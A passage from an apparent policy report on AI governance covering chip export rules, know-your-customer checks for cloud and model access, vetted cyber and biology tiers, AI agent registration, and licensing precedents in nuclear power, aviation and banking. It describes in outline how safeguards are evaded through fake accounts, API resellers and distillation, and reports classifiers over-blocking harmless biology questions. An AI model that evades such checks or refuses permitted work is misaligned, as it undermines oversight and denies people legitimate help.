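BIS then acted without waiting for Congress. Its interim rule, in force since 19 November 2026, applies to the chips inside the data centre rather than the rental itself. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The rule also applies if the data centre takes on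 such customers later. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. At the effective speed used above, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, which makes the new rule far stricter than a 10^26 threshold. The rule is based on how much capacity the data centre provides, rather than how much work a customer has done. It adds together data centres that are linked to work as one, but a customer that rents from unconnected companies may be able to stay below the limit at each.

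The licence requirement depends on customer checks, because a data centre operator can't tell whether it needs a licence until it knows who owns its customers. ABC News reports that overseas data centres serving companies in the listed countries must identify their end users.

The House China committee's chairman welcomed the rule as "an important step" in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). But Rogelberg (2026) reported in December, in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, that Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips in data centres on American soil. The Commerce Department has allowed this under both Biden and Trump. An export rule does not easily cover chips that never leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act could cover them, because it would regulate remote access to chips.

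### Shenzhen University and Megaspeed

In August 2024, Reuters reported on public tender documents showing that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account. The university bought the account through a Chinese intermediary to use servers with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips for an unspecified project. American companies could not sell these chips to China without a licence, but this rental was lawful under the BIS opinions. Amazon said it complied with US trade law.

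Egan and Heim's scheme would have missed this customer, which is arguably the right result for a scheme aimed at frontier models. At $2 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys 14,000 chip-hours, enough for about one five-thousandth of 10^26 operations. BIS's 2024 proposal would have covered the account, since it had no minimum size and extended to foreign resellers. But an identity check would have confirmed what the university had already published in its tender. Amazon would still have had no legal reason to refuse, and identity checks matter only if there are also rules on which customers a provider must turn away.

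Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a harder case because the provider itself is under suspicion. It started in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* puts its reported purchases of Nvidia hardware since 2023 at $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion, including more than 136,000 chips. If those chips all matched the H100 and worked together, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

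US officials suspect that some of the hardware went to China in breach of export controls. Megaspeed denies breaking the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month.

In February 2025, Singapore began its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reported that by mid-November 2026 Singapore's police had found no offence but were still investigating.

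On 23 November, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The stated reason was a "significant risk" that the company was or would become involved in diverting chips (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). The listing does not say that a diversion took place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026). In December, US authorities charged a Chinese chief executive whom they accuse of working with Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology to China (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026). Neither the listing nor the charge is a finding that Megaspeed broke the law.

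Megaspeed openly rented chips to Chinese companies, which is also different from moving chips to China. Under BIS's published opinions, the rental needed no licence. The November rule, however, makes claims about the legality of earlier arrangements, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

Even without a finding, the sequence of events suggests that the response was slow. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only after investigators had asked for its records, and the Entity List entry came about two years after the investigation began. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been slow. Requiring Megaspeed to check its own customers would have helped only if it did so honestly. Ensuring that requires a regulator who can inspect the provider, which is difficult when the provider and its data centres are abroad.

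### Privacy, foreign clouds and private data centres

Cloud customers pay for confidentiality, and a developer's training code and data may be its most valuable property. Providers even sell "confidential computing", which prevents them from seeing what the customer is doing. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only the customer's identity and the chip-hours used, both of which the provider already has. This is a good answer for the basic scheme, but a weaker one for the verifying role that Heim and colleagues added.

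Because of that privacy, the provider learns little about the work itself. Heim and colleagues think a provider can probably tell training from inference (running a finished model) and measure how much compute a job has used. It can't tell what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test unless it sees the customer's code and data. Training has also become harder to tell from inference, because developers now spend much of their training compute on having a model generate answers and learn from the results, and generating answers looks like inference.

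Egan and Heim note that a project may use two to four times the compute of its final training run, because developers experiment along the way. A provider that counts all of a customer's compute will therefore sometimes flag one whose model is well below the threshold. These mistakes are tolerable if the threshold is near the frontier, because it would cover perhaps a few dozen customers, far fewer than a bank has to screen, and officials could look into each of them individually.

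Customers can still use shell companies to get around the check. Egan and Heim expected the federal register of company owners to help, but American companies no longer have to report to it.

Customers could also move abroad. In 2023, Egan and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were large enough for a big training run, most of them owned by American technology companies. They argued that this gave the United States time to agree common standards with its allies, and that it could withhold chips from countries that refused. Heim and colleagues likewise concluded that their plan would succeed only if other countries adopted it. The threat to withhold chips depends on foreign demand for American ones, so it weakens as China's own chips improve.

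The most serious gap is in-house computing, because some of the largest AI developers own their data centres. Google can train a model on its own chips, so there is no seller to check the customer. Egan and Heim suggested extending the record-keeping duties to in-house use, which they thought would probably need new legal authority. Heim and colleagues agreed that a company should not escape the rules by calling its computing internal. But a company that checks itself is reporting its own activity to the government rather than checking a customer, and officials would need some other way, such as inspections or electricity records, to find out whether the report is true.

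## Know-your-customer rules for users of AI models

Cloud providers can check the customers who train AI models, but most people use a finished model through the developer's own app or API, so the developer is well placed to run a second check. According to BlueDot Impact, this check could include proof of identity, a statement of intended use, a risk profile, monitoring of customers' prompts and the model's answers, and reports of suspicious activity to law enforcement. Anthropic and OpenAI already do much of this under their own rules.

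Their approach resembles the screening of DNA orders. Software first examines the request, and the company looks closely at the customer only if the request is for something dangerous.

### What an ordinary account gets

According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted customers.

Every request to a Fable model passes through classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to recognise dangerous subjects. Requests for help building an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and questions about virology, toxicology or drug design usually go to a less capable Opus model, with a notice explaining the switch. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers also read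 files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's question was harmless.

Anthropic asks only some ordinary users for identification. They must show a physical government photo ID, and sometimes take a live selfie, through an outside company, Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists repeated policy violations, being under 18 and signing up from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* says the check can give users whose accounts are flagged as possibly fraudulent a chance to appeal before a ban. OpenAI can deactivate an account if the user improperly shares its API keys (the codes that let software use the account) or doesn't complete a required identity check.

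### Vetted access for security and biology

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how many people should have their strongest hacking tools. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after verifying them (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos by June. Both companies now use tiered access. OpenAI has renamed its Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak, and Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program.

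| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Individuals: government ID, paid plan, hardware security key. Organisations: who they are and what work they plan | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | The organisation's security work and trustworthiness | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus specialised cyber models |
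| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | ID or business registration, description of the work, account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | The same, plus a professional record, stricter security and staff background checks | Authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses, and exploit development |
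| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | An in-depth review carried out with the US government | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, scientific purpose, controls against misuse by staff | General models for approved biology work |

The highest tiers have further conditions. OpenAI requires separate approval for its GPT-6 Cyber model, even for organisations already in Daybreak Red. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, publicly describes its services, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent redacted report or client reference. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets a target of two days for Defense Access decisions and two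 weeks for Red Team Access. For some requirements, including background checks, the organisation only has to attest that it complies, which was also a weakness of the DEA's pharmacy registrations.

There are fewer options for biology. OpenAI offers a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, which has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic has set up a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government.

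The usual penalty for a breach is loss of access. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion, and can remove participants who serve customers through the programme without separate approval. OpenAI forbids resale. Individuals who remove their hardware key can lose access to Daybreak but keep their ordinary account, and must verify their identity and apply again to return (OpenAI). The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* are stricter. A customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, can lose access without a refund, and must cover third parties' claims arising from use that violates the terms.

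These approvals resemble licences, but companies grant them and no law requires them. A customer removed by Anthropic can still apply to OpenAI. Specialized Access comes closest to a state licence because the government takes part in the review.

### Whether the capabilities are dangerous enough

The argument for legally requiring know-your-customer checks has three premises: some capabilities could do great harm even if only a few people misused them, companies can identify those people, and one company's refusal to serve them makes misuse less likely. If all three are true, a law would stop careful companies from losing customers to careless ones.

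For biology, much of the evidence for the first premise comes from the company that sells the models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex tasks and could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else. Anthropic later tested Mythos 5.1 with expert attackers, automated evaluations and an exercise that paired PhD biologists with AI specialists. It found the model more capable than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk level in its policy. A company may exaggerate its model's power to attract attention, but Anthropic probably believes its warning about Fable 5, because it blocked almost all biology questions when it launched the model, which frustrated paying customers.

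The evidence on hacking is more public. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, but it found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A week later, two models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, which the NCSC called "a significant step up in cyber capability" (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*). Because the first finding concerns tools criminals already use and the second concerns the best models, together they support requiring customer checks for the strongest models but not for every chatbot.

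### Telling customers apart

It is often hard to tell a user's purpose from the request alone. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, first isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Anthropic uses these examples to show why harmful and beneficial biology can look alike, and why its classifier blocks both.

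Verifying a customer's identity helps, but it doesn't reveal their motives. In effect, the vetted tiers check whether an applicant belongs to an established institution, has a professional record and has something to lose. These checks probably exclude many criminals but are less effective against an insider at a respectable laboratory, which may be why OpenAI asks biology customers to name someone responsible for managing insider threats.

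The checks also exclude honest people. Anthropic's August update cut biology-related switches to weaker models by about 85 percent, mainly for people with everyday health questions, students and clinicians. Many harmless questions could still be blocked after such a cut. If the old classifier had blocked 200,000 a day, 30,000 would remain. Professional biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus-class models when Anthropic expanded its support for scientists, although a first group had joined the life sciences programme. An unaffiliated biologist can't meet the conditions for OpenAI's biology tier. According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

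Even approved users can lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI discovered an error in its verification process and removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user wrote that everything had worked until 19 August, when they got a message that their identity could not be verified or their account was ineligible. This is a single, unverified complaint, but under OpenAI's rules, support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it.

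A statute could give refused applicants the right to be told why and to appeal. It could also make wrongful refusals more common if it fined companies for admitting dangerous customers but not for turning away legitimate ones. Companies would then have the same incentive as banks that close accounts to avoid risk.

### What happens to anonymous use

BlueDot Impact's main privacy objection is that identity checks connect a real name to conversations that may be very personal. Some people use AI as a therapist or a close friend. Under Anthropic's arrangement, Persona holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can look at them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic doesn't use them to train models, but it may have to hand them over in response to valid legal process. Anthropic's cyber programme normally requires customers to let it retain their data to investigate misuse.

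BlueDot Impact points out that few private conversations need the capabilities that justify these checks. A person asking about depression or a violent spouse doesn't need a model that can write exploits. A legal duty could apply only when someone asks for restricted capabilities, and everyone else could use a model without showing ID. But identity checks are already spreading beyond such requests. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* describes pressure on AI companies to reduce fraud and underage use, and both are reasons to check ordinary accounts.

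Checking every user quickly would also be hard. When the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, the company disabled both models for all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time (ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*).

### Whether one company's refusal matters

The NCSC attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Martin. Resellers pass other people's requests through accounts they control, so the developer may know the reseller but not the person asking, just as a bank may know only a shell company and not the person behind it. Better customer checks could shut down some resellers, but they can't affect an open model the attacker has already downloaded.

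Several conditions of the vetted tiers make access harder to share. Individual Daybreak users need a physical security key, Anthropic limits how many people can use its higher tiers, and GPT-6 Cyber works through the API only from approved internet addresses. Ordinary accounts generally have fewer such protections and are probably easier to resell. Criminals can do less harm with them, but those exploiting familiar weaknesses may not need the most powerful model.

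Developers can also use ordinary accounts for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic describes industrial-scale distillation through thousands of fake accounts and warns that others could then release the copied capabilities without adequate safeguards. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build a competitor.

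Identity checks would make distillation more expensive, but perhaps not by enough to prevent it. Suppose a company wants 10 million answers and can collect 2,000 from each account before the developer notices, so it needs 5,000 accounts. If an identity check adds $100 to the cost of each false account, the company's costs rise by $500,000. That would stop a student, but not a company that would otherwise spend many millions of dollars developing the same capabilities itself. As with structured bank deposits, each account can look innocent, so developers need to find accounts that are working together. Anthropic has also changed its API to block one publicly documented distillation technique, a defence that doesn't depend on knowing who the customer is.

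The third premise is only partly true. A refusal matters while the best restricted models are clearly better than anything a refused customer could get elsewhere. A duty on all sellers would stop that customer from moving to a less careful American company, but it would become less useful as downloadable models caught up. BlueDot Impact suggests making a capability generally available once society has adapted to it. A law could do this by requiring regular reviews of which capabilities still need identity checks. The strongest case is for a narrow duty with such reviews and a right of appeal.

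### When the customer is an AI agent

An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out a general instruction using tools such as email or a web browser. Agents complicate identity checks because the account holder may not be the one giving instructions. If a testing firm with Red Team Access runs an agent that accepts jobs from its clients' agents, Anthropic can identify the firm, but the request may have come from an unknown person and passed through several agents.

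Anthropic's current rules avoid much of this problem by requiring a firm approved to provide a managed service to have its own employees use the model and review the results. The firm's clients never prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model directly. These limits would be hard to keep if firms wanted agents to deal with each other without waiting for an employee.

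*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that governments register AI agents themselves. Hadfield uses an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, in which someone gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website. The agent might sign supply contracts, set prices and hire workers. A supplier who never gets paid needs to know whom to sue. Companies already solve this problem by registering a legal address and a representative who can receive court papers. Hadfield wants agents to have public, durable and traceable identities too, which under some liability rules would link each agent to an accountable person or business.

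Anyone dealing with an agent would legally have to verify its registration. If the agent broke the law or failed to meet safety requirements, the government could revoke the registration, and lawful businesses would have to stop dealing with it. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch", though it would cut the agent off from lawful business without shutting down the software. Private registers could cover their own members, but Hadfield argues that only a public one could handle claims by third parties.

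The shell-company experiments give reason to doubt that businesses would check. Checks may be easier with agents, because software could look up a registration automatically during each transaction. But an agent registered to a shell company could be traced only to that company. Revocation would also have to apply to the operator as well as the agent, or the operator could register a copy of the same agent the next day.

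The law might eventually let AI agents own property and be sued in their own name, as companies can. Hadfield thinks the agents would then need assets or insurance to pay claims. Otherwise an operator could give an agent very little money and let it take large risks. Shavell found the same problem with firms that can't pay for the harm they cause. Registering agents would help victims identify whom to sue, but it wouldn't ensure that the defendant could pay.

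## Licences for nuclear plants, aircraft makers, banks and professions

Registration shows who is responsible for an activity, and licensing also lets an authority check whether that party can do it safely and pay for an accident. Reactor operators, aircraft makers, banks and doctors have worked under licences for decades. American reactors and airlines have excellent safety records, but licensed banks still fail, and in many ordinary occupations licensing seems to raise prices without improving the work.

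### Nuclear plants

A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States traditionally needs a permit to build the plant and a licence to run it, both from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Since 1989 it has also been able to apply for both at once. The application covers the site, the design, the emergency plans and the company's finances. The people who work the controls need their own licences. An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, advises the NRC on the hazards.

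Much of the review concerns accidents that have never happened. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely they are. They list the events that could start an accident, then multiply the chance of each by the chance that every safeguard fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 50 years, each of its two emergency generators fails 1 time in 50, and the staff then fail to restore power in time 1 time in 10. If the generators fail independently, the yearly chance of core damage from this sequence is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 1.25 million.

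The weak point is the assumption that the generators fail independently. If a tenth of generator failures have a cause that disables both machines, such as a flood, the chance rises almost sixfold, to about 1 in 215,000. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all the backup power.

The NRC also keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant, usually at least two. They have offices on site and can see the control room, the maintenance work and the records. The NRC moves them after a few years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

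No member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by an American commercial reactor. Licensing is probably part of the reason, but nobody can say how much it contributed, because there are no unlicensed commercial reactors for comparison. Owners also have a strong financial incentive to avoid wrecking a reactor, and operators set up their own inspection body after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. That plant had a valid licence at the time of the accident. The NRC tightened training and inspection afterwards, so the good record since then is partly due to what regulators learned from it.

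The costs are just as hard to assign. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing one design for NRC review. That expense clearly comes from regulation, although a careful company would have done some of the analysis anyway. Regulation's share is less clear for the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Their licence took about four years, but construction took more than eleven, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion. The main contractor went bankrupt before the reactors were finished. Most of the delay came after the licence was granted, although some design changes during construction still needed the NRC's agreement.

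### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress used the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to press the NRC to work faster, and President Trump went further with an executive order in May 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the order gave the agency 18 months to revise all its regulations. It also required the agency to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of old ones within 12. The NRC's chairman, a former resident inspector, called the result "the most comprehensive redesign of our regulatory system in nearly 50 years", as quoted by Power Magazine.

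Within a year of the order, the NRC (2026) had issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower, and renewed the licences of 18 reactors, one of them in under 12 months. It had also finished Part 53, a set of licensing rules for any type of reactor. The old rules assumed a reactor cooled by ordinary water, so makers of other designs had to apply for exemptions from requirements that didn't fit (NRC).

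Removing those exemptions should not reduce safety, but other changes reduce scrutiny. In November 2026 the NRC limited the advisory committee's reviews to novel designs and significant safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). An October rule lets applicants rely on safety authorisations that the Energy Department or the War Department has already given to demonstration reactors (NRC). The DEA similarly relied on state licences when it registered pharmacies, and this kind of arrangement depends on the quality of the first agency's review. The NRC is also reconsidering the assumption behind its exposure limits, that every dose of radiation carries some risk.

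It will take a long time to tell from the accident record whether these changes are safe. The NRC's usual benchmark is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per reactor per year. With about 95 reactors, that means roughly one such accident a century. If the risk rose tenfold, there would still be almost a 40 percent chance of no such accident in the next ten years.

### Airlines and aircraft makers

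The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft built there. Airlines, repair shops, pilots and mechanics also need certificates. The type certificate is a product approval, because it covers the design rather than the firm. The certificates for factories, airlines and crews are licences.

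From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew about 90 million flights with one passenger death. Deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 percent in the two decades to 2018. A later exception was the January 2025 collision between an army helicopter and a regional jet over Washington, which killed 67 people.

Here too, certification explains only part of the improvement. Engines and navigation got better, independent investigators published the cause of each crash, and airlines shared reports of near misses. But some of the gain depended on licensing, because the FAA could make every airline and manufacturer adopt a lesson learned from one of them.

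The FAA has never had enough engineers to check a whole airliner, and it has relied on manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years. Other countries do the same. Since 2009 the FAA has delegated this work mainly through the Organization Designation Authorization, which lets a company run a unit of its own staff to make findings on the FAA's behalf. The company was meant to handle routine, well-understood items so that the FAA could concentrate on new and dangerous ones. In practice these employees, who remain on the company's payroll, often do more than 90 percent of the certification work.

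### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to compete with a new Airbus. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and placed differently, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down without a command from the pilot. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle between its nose and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one.

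The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. These included the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA was supposed to keep new and dangerous items like this for itself.

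Boeing had a strong reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.

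The FAA also missed the most important test result. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing repeated the result in at least six internal documents, and at least four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of it. The House investigators found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

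In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Within hours it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know about the increase in power. Boeing never submitted certification documents on the stronger version, according to the inspector general's findings in AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). It also did not reanalyse what would happen if the system failed. That June, one of the FAA representatives at Boeing raised concerns about a faulty sensor and about MCAS activating repeatedly. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the representative did not pass them on.

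The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots, whose manual did not explain the system, lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A few weeks later, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, MCAS brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 and killed 157 more people, for a total of 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted.

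Delegation was one of several causes. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the EU had banned it for nine years. The day before the crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the tail control, which saved the plane. The captain's log entry left out that step. But these are reasons to expect that some crew would fail to cope with the fault, as the 2012 test had already indicated.

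In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General, the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. In several cases Boeing's representatives broke no rule by staying silent, because they had no duty to report what they knew. More FAA engineers would therefore have helped only if they had asked the right questions. A duty to disclose would probably have cost less than hiring them, and it would have brought the 10-second test to the attention of someone not paid by Boeing.

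### What changed afterwards

The Boeing 737 MAX returned to service in late 2020, after Boeing changed its MCAS flight-control software to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and activate only once per event. Pilots now also had to train in a simulator. That December, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the agency a say in which company employees act on its behalf.

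The repair also had problems. A Republican-led inquiry by the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure, the same question that was at issue in 2012. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations are still open. One is to update the rule on fitting new technology into old designs, which allowed Boeing to certify the MAX as the twelfth variant of an aircraft from 1967.

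The FAA also took back work from Boeing, stopping it from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates cover individual aircraft, so the change put FAA inspectors at the end of the production line but did not change how designs were reviewed. It also did not prevent a panel from blowing out of a MAX in flight in January 2024. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that weak oversight had limited the FAA's ability to catch production faults.

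This time the FAA capped production at 38 MAX aircraft a month, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025 after inspectors had reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). It also gradually returned the authority to issue aircraft certificates. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued them in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 Boeing resumed the work for both the 737 MAX and the 787, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time finding problems earlier in manufacturing. The same argument originally justified delegating certification to Boeing, but this time the company had to earn that authority over several years.

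### Banks

A bank's licence is called a charter. In the United States, founders apply to a state or to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), and nearly always need deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They submit a business plan, show that they have enough capital, and name the directors and managers. Regulators in many countries apply a "fit and proper" test to these people, checking their honesty, competence and finances. The regulators can block an appointment and sometimes ban a person from banking.

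Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank that lends $100, using $92 of borrowed money and $8 of capital, can survive a 5 percent loss but not a 10 percent one. Capital rules address Shavell's problem of firms with too few assets by making the owners put more of their money at risk. Regulators use stress tests to check that a bank's capital would last through a severe recession.

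Licensing has not stopped banks from failing. About 465 American banks failed between 2008 and 2012. No depositor has lost insured money since the FDIC began work in 1934, but that is mainly because of the insurance. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the supervisors had seen the problems but had not acted forcefully enough.

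Banking also has a study of how licensing affects competition. The number of new American banks fell from more than 100 a year before the financial crisis to almost none after it, and bankers blamed regulation. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2016 that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened without any change in the rules, because low interest rates and a weak economy made new banks unprofitable. The Federal Reserve regulates banks, so its economists have some interest in finding that regulation was not the main cause, but the timing of the fall fits their explanation.

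### Professions

A person typically has to complete a course, pass an examination and register with a board that can take the licence away to practise medicine, law or hairdressing in an American state. According to a 2015 White House review, the share of workers who need a state licence rose from less than 5 percent in the early 1950s to about a quarter.

The effects of licensing are easier to measure in the professions than in nuclear power, because states license different occupations and change their rules at different times. Researchers can compare the same job with and without a licence, or under strict and lenient rules. The White House review found higher prices in 9 of 11 studies of stricter licensing but better quality in only 2 of 12. One study found that a child's check-up was 3 to 16 percent cheaper in states that let nurse practitioners do more without a doctor's supervision,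 and it found no increase in infant deaths. On an online platform for home repairs, customers gave far more weight to reviews and prices than to whether a tradesperson had a licence. Stricter licensing rules were associated with higher prices there, but not with greater customer satisfaction.

The best evidence for licensing comes from midwifery in the early twentieth century. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and economists who compared them found that licensing cut deaths among mothers by about 7 percent. Bad midwifery could kill, and a mother had little means of judging a midwife's skill beforehand, whereas a homeowner can see whether a wall has been painted well. Licensing therefore seems worthwhile where mistakes are grave and customers can't detect them in time.

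### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees at the expense of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal outcome, because firms care intensely about their regulator while each member of the public has little at stake. Capture can happen without bribes, because officials may depend on firms for information, hope to work for them later, or hear from them every day.

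Industry control over licensing is clearest in the professions, where the law often puts practitioners in charge of the board. In North Carolina, dentists held six of the eight seats on the dental board when it ordered non-dentists, who charged less, to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a board controlled by practitioners is not immune from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

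The House investigators used the term "regulatory capture" for the FAA. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour over a rudder cable on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 percent thought the agency delegated too much to industry. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 percent of Boeing's FAA representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure". An internal investigation also found that the FAA office overseeing Southwest had let the airline fly 88 aircraft despite knowing that required inspections were incomplete.

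Some of this may be due to weak agencies rather than captured ones, since an agency without enough staff has to trust the company even if its officials have no wish to please it. AirlineGeeks' *Watchdog Faults FAA's Oversight of United's Maintenance Practices* attributes missed inspections at United to staff shortages. The overruled engineers are better evidence of capture, because FAA managers set aside expertise the agency had. The NRC's new speed is a different case because an elected president ordered it publicly, so although the industry benefits, voters know whom to hold responsible.

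### What made licences work

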